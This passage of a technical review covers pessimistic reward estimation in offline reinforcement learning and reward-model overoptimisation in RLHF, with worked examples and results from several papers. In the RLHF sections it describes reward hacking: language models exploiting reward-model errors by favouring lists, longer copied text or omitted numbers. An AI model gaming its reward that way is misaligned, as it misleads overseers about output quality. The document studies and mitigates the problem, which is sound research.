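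Setting missing rewards to zero lets the learner use unlabelled records, which still show where actions lead. One reason this works is that the learner averages over similar records. If the reward for some state and action is r, and people have labelled a fraction f of its records, the average reward in the log is f × r. When people choose which records to label at random, f is about the same everywhere, so all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. But if f varies, the zeros can change the ranking. For example, an action with a reward of 1 and 10% of its records labelled averages 0.1, so it ranks below an action with a reward of 0.5 and half of its records labelled, which averages 0.25.

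Another reason, given by Yu and colleagues, is that a zero label can never be too high, whereas a reward model makes errors in both directions and policy optimisation favours the actions it overestimates. Zero labels satisfy step 1 of the guarantee without an estimate of Γ.

Neither reason applies to an agent that controls its own monitoring. Counting ⊥ as 0 failed on the small grids, where f was 1 when the agent asked to see its reward and 0 when it didn't. Zero was also far above the true reward for entering a penalty cell.

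### Penalising uncertain predictions

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model and make it pessimistic. Their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), trains ten reward models on the labelled records and gives each record the reward

max { lowest of the ten predictions − k × their standard deviation, 0 }

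A very large k makes almost every reward zero, as in the method of Yu and colleagues. In a simpler version that starts from the average prediction, k = 0 gives ordinary reward prediction.

PDS sets k automatically from the average predicted reward for labelled records, μ, and for unlabelled ones, μ̂. The value is 25 × (μ − μ̂)/|μ|, or 0 if μ̂ is higher. If μ is 1.0 and μ̂ is 0.9, k is 2.5. If the models wrongly predict high rewards for unfamiliar records, as the linear model did for dry cacti, μ̂ rises and the penalty shrinks, leaving the minimum over the ten models as the only protection. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this weakness.

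For linear MDPs, Hu and colleagues prove that the loss is, with high probability, at most about

A/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + B/√(N₀C₀)

Here N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled records, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy's path. A and B depend on the task and only logarithmically on the amount of data. Unlimited unlabelled data removes the first term, which reflects uncertainty about where actions lead, but doesn't affect the second. Halving the second term takes four times as many labels of the same quality. Unlabelled data helps most in long tasks, because A grows as 1/(1 − γ)² and B only as 1/(1 − γ). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this theory beyond linear models.

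Hu and colleagues tested PDS on Hopper and on a two-legged robot called Walker2d, with 50,000 labelled and, in the cases shown here, 100,000 unlabelled records. The scores are averages over five seeds:

| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | Zero labels | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
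| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium | Medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS did best in five of these six cases. It's hard to credit this to better reward estimates, because PDS also did better than learning from the true rewards, scoring 101.4 against 15.8 in the last row. The altered rewards must have helped the offline learning algorithm in some other way.

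The two papers also report different results for zero labels. On Hopper with random labelled and expert unlabelled data, zero labels scored 95.9 in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 4.3 in Hu and colleagues'. On the four door and drawer tasks, zero labels beat plain reward prediction in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but in Hu and colleagues' they scored 57.2 and reward prediction scored 105.5. Hu and colleagues used a different offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), and their Hopper log had two unlabelled records for each labelled one, compared with a hundred in Yu and colleagues'. Neither paper isolates the effect of these differences, so the choice of algorithm may matter as much as the treatment of missing labels.

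PDS has only a small advantage over the stronger, reweighted version of zero labelling. Hu and colleagues compared the two in four AntMaze settings. PDS scored clearly higher in one (53.2 to 33.3), lower in another (29.2 to 37.2), and about the same in the other two.

### Choosing which records to label

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines which records to label when people can label only a few. It fills in the missing rewards with zero or the minimum and compares ways of picking the states to label. Trying every set quickly becomes infeasible, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 states out of 100. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the state that most improves the resulting policy, was often close to optimal, but it requires measuring how well each candidate policy performs. The most useful rewards kept the agent on the best path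 or helped it return after a mistake.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) use the labels to train a PDS reward model. They split the possible loss into a part that depends on the log, which labelling can't change, and a part that depends on the reward model's uncertainty along the best policy's path. Ideally, people would label the uncertain records on that path, but nobody knows the path in advance.

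Their method, SURE, estimates it. After each new label, SURE retrains the reward model and policy and finds the records with the highest estimated value. It then scores every unlabelled record by

reachability × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Reachability measures how often the current policy, starting from that record, reaches situations similar to the high-value ones, and σ is the reward model's uncertainty. Because the value estimates may be wrong, SURE mixes the reachability scores with the log's distribution to avoid concentrating entirely on a few promising areas.

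Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the states in a log needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return it achieved with all rewards visible. They averaged the results over 50 trials:

| Log | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

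The medium maze has about two million records, so 0.20% is roughly 4,000 labels, compared with 45,000 for random choice. In the mazes, picking the most uncertain records was hardly better than picking at random, which fits the guarantee, since reducing uncertainty away from the best path doesn't lower the bound. SURE also needed far fewer labels than random choice when Zhang and colleagues replaced IQL with two other offline algorithms.

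These results are encouraging for logs in which people can label any record. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this differs from the setting of Parisi and colleagues, where the agent has to reach a situation before it can see the reward there. Neither labelling paper covers records that nobody can label, like those from the right half of the watering robot's room. For such records, a valid Γ still has to come from assumptions about how hidden rewards relate to visible ones.

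### Stopping before the proxy misleads

Another pessimistic method limits how far the agent optimises the predicted rewards, without changing the predictions. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about an ICLR 2024 paper, studies agents that optimise an imperfect proxy for the true reward. The true return may rise at first and then fall as the agent gets better at maximising the proxy.

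The explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented by a list of numbers, one for how often it takes each action in each state. Its return is the sum of each number times the corresponding reward, so each reward function points in one direction in the space of policies. This space has flat boundaries, because the frequencies can't be negative and have to fit the environment's dynamics. In the interior, optimisation can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a boundary, it has to move along it instead, which may lower the true return.

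Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. As long as the agent moves in a direction within 90° − θ of the proxy's, the true return can't fall, so the algorithm stops when the angle exceeds this value. With θ = 30°, it stops at 60°, where each unit of movement raises the proxy return half as much as it would in the proxy's own direction. But according to the post, the agent may give up a lot of reward by stopping there, and the angles take a lot of computation to find.

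In a comment on the post, John Wentworth objects to the assumption of a bounded angle. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, he argues, optimising it loses at most 2ε, so serious failures must come from situations where the proxy isn't approximately right. His example is a bounty on dead snakes, which worked as intended until people began to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that two reward functions can seem close in the situations an agent usually encounters and still be far apart by the paper's measure, which gives every state and action equal weight. A valid θ therefore requires knowing the rewards in situations the agent hasn't encountered, just as a valid Γ does.

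## Reward models for language models

People can compare a few thousand of a language model's answers, but not all the answers it produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a reward model on these comparisons and use its scores for the remaining answers. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared. The reward model may then give poor answers high scores, and the language model learns to produce more of them.

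### Learning a score from comparisons

People usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 73%. The training loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick B. Training reduces the average loss, so if 73% of people prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is 1.

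Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a reward model that adds 10 to both fits the comparisons just as well. In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this is a problem for ensembles that use the minimum score. If one reward model happens to score all answers to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum always comes from that model. They therefore add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

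The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Alternatively, developers train the language model to maximise

average score − λ × KL

often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give each answer than the original was. For best-of-n, KL is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 512.

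### How far the comparison with Mon-MDPs goes

The answers people compared are analogous to monitored states, and new kinds of answer are analogous to unmonitored ones. But Kazemipour and colleagues treat RLHF as a different problem because its feedback is either always or never available. In a Mon-MDP, by contrast, the agent may be able to predict when it will see a reward and act to see more of them.

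Comparisons also don't meet the definition of a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or ⊥. They give only one person's preference between two answers, and another person might disagree. The hidden scores don't have to stay hidden, because developers can ask people to judge the new answers.

### The true score rises and then falls

Measuring the damage from a faulty reward model would normally require many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

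The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold score of 1.25. At 60,000 answers the score is down to 1.16. Gao and colleagues had fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

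Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that there was still no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

Random error in the proxy is unlikely to explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. Selecting for higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, but only half as fast. The labels also contained no noise, since the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one.

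Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise treats the problem as optimising a misspecified model, which can happen even when the model fits the comparisons well.

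### Ensembles and their shared errors

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum ("worst case"), or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models score two answers as follows:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
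|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 from every model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A and the two pessimistic rules favour B. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects all three rules through a robust objective, whose standard solution is

−τ × log( average of e^(−score/τ) )

This approaches the mean when τ is large and the minimum when τ is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. With τ = 1, answer A gets 0.69 and answer B gets 1.5.

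Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. In half of their experiments, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human judges disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy.

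With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

The five models shared their pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, and differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that such models would make similar mistakes. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each. On familiar data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. When picking the best of 16 sampled answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than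 half the time.

For Reddit posts, the summary that a single reward model selected beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that didn't. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, ensembles still did better, but more of the PPO runs showed overoptimisation.

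Even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chat assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so subtracting their disagreement couldn't prevent the changes.

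Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. The linear cactus ensembles failed in the same way when their starting weights were too similar.

Studies disagree about which rule is best. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally worse than the mean, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favours the minimum. With only five models, the minimum is a fairly mild form of pessimism. If their scores are normally distributed, the lowest averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.87 for the lowest of 20.

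### Noisy labels and unfamiliar answers

Reward models can disagree because people gave inconsistent labels or because an answer is unlike any in the training data. Coste and colleagues' results show both causes. The variance between reward models was already much higher with noisy labels before PPO had changed the language model, which must be due to the noise. The variance then rose about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, as the answers became less familiar, compared with about 20% during training with the variance penalty. Ensembles helped more when the labels were noisy, which suggests that a good part of their benefit came from averaging out labelling errors.

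*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the two sources of uncertainty separately, through disagreement between models and variance among human judges, and lowers the reward for both. Lowering it for variance among judges is harder to justify as a remedy for wrong extrapolation. If judges are evenly split between two good answers, neither answer is a mistake, and more labels won't remove the split.

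The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' study are clearer evidence of wrong extrapolation, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Random labelling errors wouldn't make all the reward models favour lists. The copied passages show a trend that continued too far, because people slightly preferred summaries with some copying and training greatly amplified this.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy directly. The paper treats a language model's choice of each *token*, a word or part of a word, as an action. It calls an answer "supported" if the reward model's training data would make every token in it possible at that point. The researchers paired answers from RLHF training with answers from the initial language model and checked whether the reward model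 and a gold model agreed on which was better. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model's advantage over chance was about two-thirds smaller on pairs with unsupported answers.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of this drop. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, but training also favoured answers that the reward model overrated. A cleaner test would use unfamiliar answers that had not been optimised for a high score.

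### Keeping to familiar answers

Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), gives every unsupported token the lowest possible action value:

Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ)

BSPO leaves the usual update for supported tokens unchanged. It resembles Monitored MBIE-EB, which substitutes the minimum for rewards the agent has never seen, but BSPO uses a learned model instead of a count to decide what is unfamiliar. An extra output on the reward model predicts which tokens are likely in the training data, so BSPO doesn't need several reward models. Dai and colleagues report that it prevented overoptimisation better than the methods they compared it with.

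Under this definition, a token is unsupported if its probability is exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so a practical version needs a cut-off above zero. The choice of cut-off matters because answers contain many tokens. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of falling below the cut-off, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one that does.

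*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers an answer's reward according to how far the reward model's internal features for it are from those for typical answers. If the reward model is linear in these features, this penalty has a justification similar to the offline guarantee for pessimism. Suppose length is the only feature, typical answers have a standard deviation of 50 words, and the reward model's typical error on them is 0.2. An answer 400 words longer than average is 8 standard deviations away, so the reward model's error on it is at most 8 × 0.2 = 1.6.

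The bound assumes that the error is also linear in the features. If extra length improves answers up to a point and then makes them worse, the error can grow faster than the bound allows. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern in their example of overlong answers.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity from prediction error. They let a language model answer the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for those answers. The network predicts typical answers well and unusual ones badly. For best-of-n sampling, the score becomes

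reward − λ × (squared prediction error)

The language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has about 3 billion parameters. An automatic check of the final answer measures true performance, so no gold model is involved. Each cell in this table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent:

| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
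| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Yu, Wu and Block also report a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares their method's highest accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. They describe accuracy as rising steadily with n, although it fell by 1.5 points from its peak.

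On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The penalty alone picks the most typical answer, whatever its quality. The reward model therefore made the selection of answers worse, and subtracting a penalty from its scores only partly corrected this. The reward model's errors on these problems may not have been limited to unusual answers. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so it was also working outside its training data.

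Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one published example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution first out of 1,000. With the penalty, the solution dropped to 996th, and Yu, Wu and Block think this was probably because it didn't put the result in the required format. Typical answers follow the format, so the penalty can favour correct answers without detecting mistakes in the reasoning. The penalty would also count against a correct but unusual solution.

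The extra computation is small. Scoring an answer requires two more network passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model. Larger prediction networks had about half the prediction error but slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K, because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. Predicting the features of a random network, a common exploration method, worked much less well. Its best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's own features in the same test.

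### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, don't estimate uncertainty separately. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and keeps training it to minimise

[ average score of its own best-of-n picks − average score of reference answers ] + β × loss on the human comparisons

In each round, the language model generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and training lowers the highest score relative to that of a reference answer. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons. PET therefore lowers an answer's score when the comparisons don't determine it and the answer would otherwise score highest. An ensemble relies on random differences between its members to find such low scores. In the linear cactus model, PET would lower the undetermined weight until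 the robot no longer chose the cactus.

A smaller β makes the reward model more pessimistic, so developers must still choose how cautious to be. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic scores does about as well as it would with any other reward model, provided the comparison data covers the answers selected using that other model. As in the offline setting, the guarantee does not extend to good answers outside the data.

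On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with PET beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. This is a useful gain, although the human summaries still won most of the comparisons. Because a win rate measures the quality of the summaries, it can't be used to tell whether the gain came from scoring unfamiliar answers better or from handling noisy comparisons better.

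Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on the pessimistic scores with PPO and no KL penalty. The model moved far from its starting point, but its results were still comparable to or better than those of other current methods. PET adds a training stage in which the language model writes several answers per prompt, but afterwards developers run only one reward model.

### The cost of estimating uncertainty

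The botanical garden experiment used 500 reward networks. For language models, even five take a lot of memory and computation, because each may have billions of parameters and has to score every answer during training. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews less demanding designs in which the models share most of their parameters. One comparison it cites found that small add-ons throughout the network protected better against exploitation than separate output layers. Sharing parameters saves memory, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes the models more likely to make the same errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

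*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers ensembles to require too much computation for training in which the language model constantly writes new answers. Its reward model predicts an interval instead of a single score, and a method called conformal prediction adjusts the interval's width using held-out examples. For instance, developers might widen the intervals until 90% of them contain the correct score. The language model's training then takes the width into account.

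The usual guarantee for conformal prediction requires new examples to resemble the held-out ones, but in RLHF the new examples gradually become different. If the held-out set contains no answers in list format, a 90% success rate on it is weak evidence of how often the intervals would be right for lists.

### KL penalties, fresh labels and automatic checks

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. The penalty doesn't require an estimate of the reward model's errors, but it penalises a real improvement as much as an exploit if both are equally far from the original answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given KL was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their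 training settings.

Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Less capable models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds pessimism to DPO to address overoptimisation. If two answers have estimated rewards of 1.01 and 1.00 but the first estimate is much less certain, ordinary DPO favours the first answer, while a pessimistic version favours the second.

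Fresh labels deal with wrong extrapolation more directly. Developers pause training, have people compare the new answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the language model covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the final gold score is

d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k

The last term is the gain from relabelling. It grows with log k, so a second stage adds 0.69βd but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage. Under it, relabelling does not change the losses in the α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with noise.

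*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this approach with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method, but it left less room for optimisation. With human judges, each round would require a new set of comparisons.

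For some tasks, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. If the correct solution to a maths problem is known, the program can score any attempt, however unusual, without extrapolating. When the program also picks among n attempts, increasing n can't lower the accuracy.

Such checks aren't available for most summaries or advice, and they cover only what their designers chose to test. A program that compares final results, for example, would accept a correct number reached through faulty reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries show a similar problem with a learned score for factual accuracy. A short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it is also less useful.
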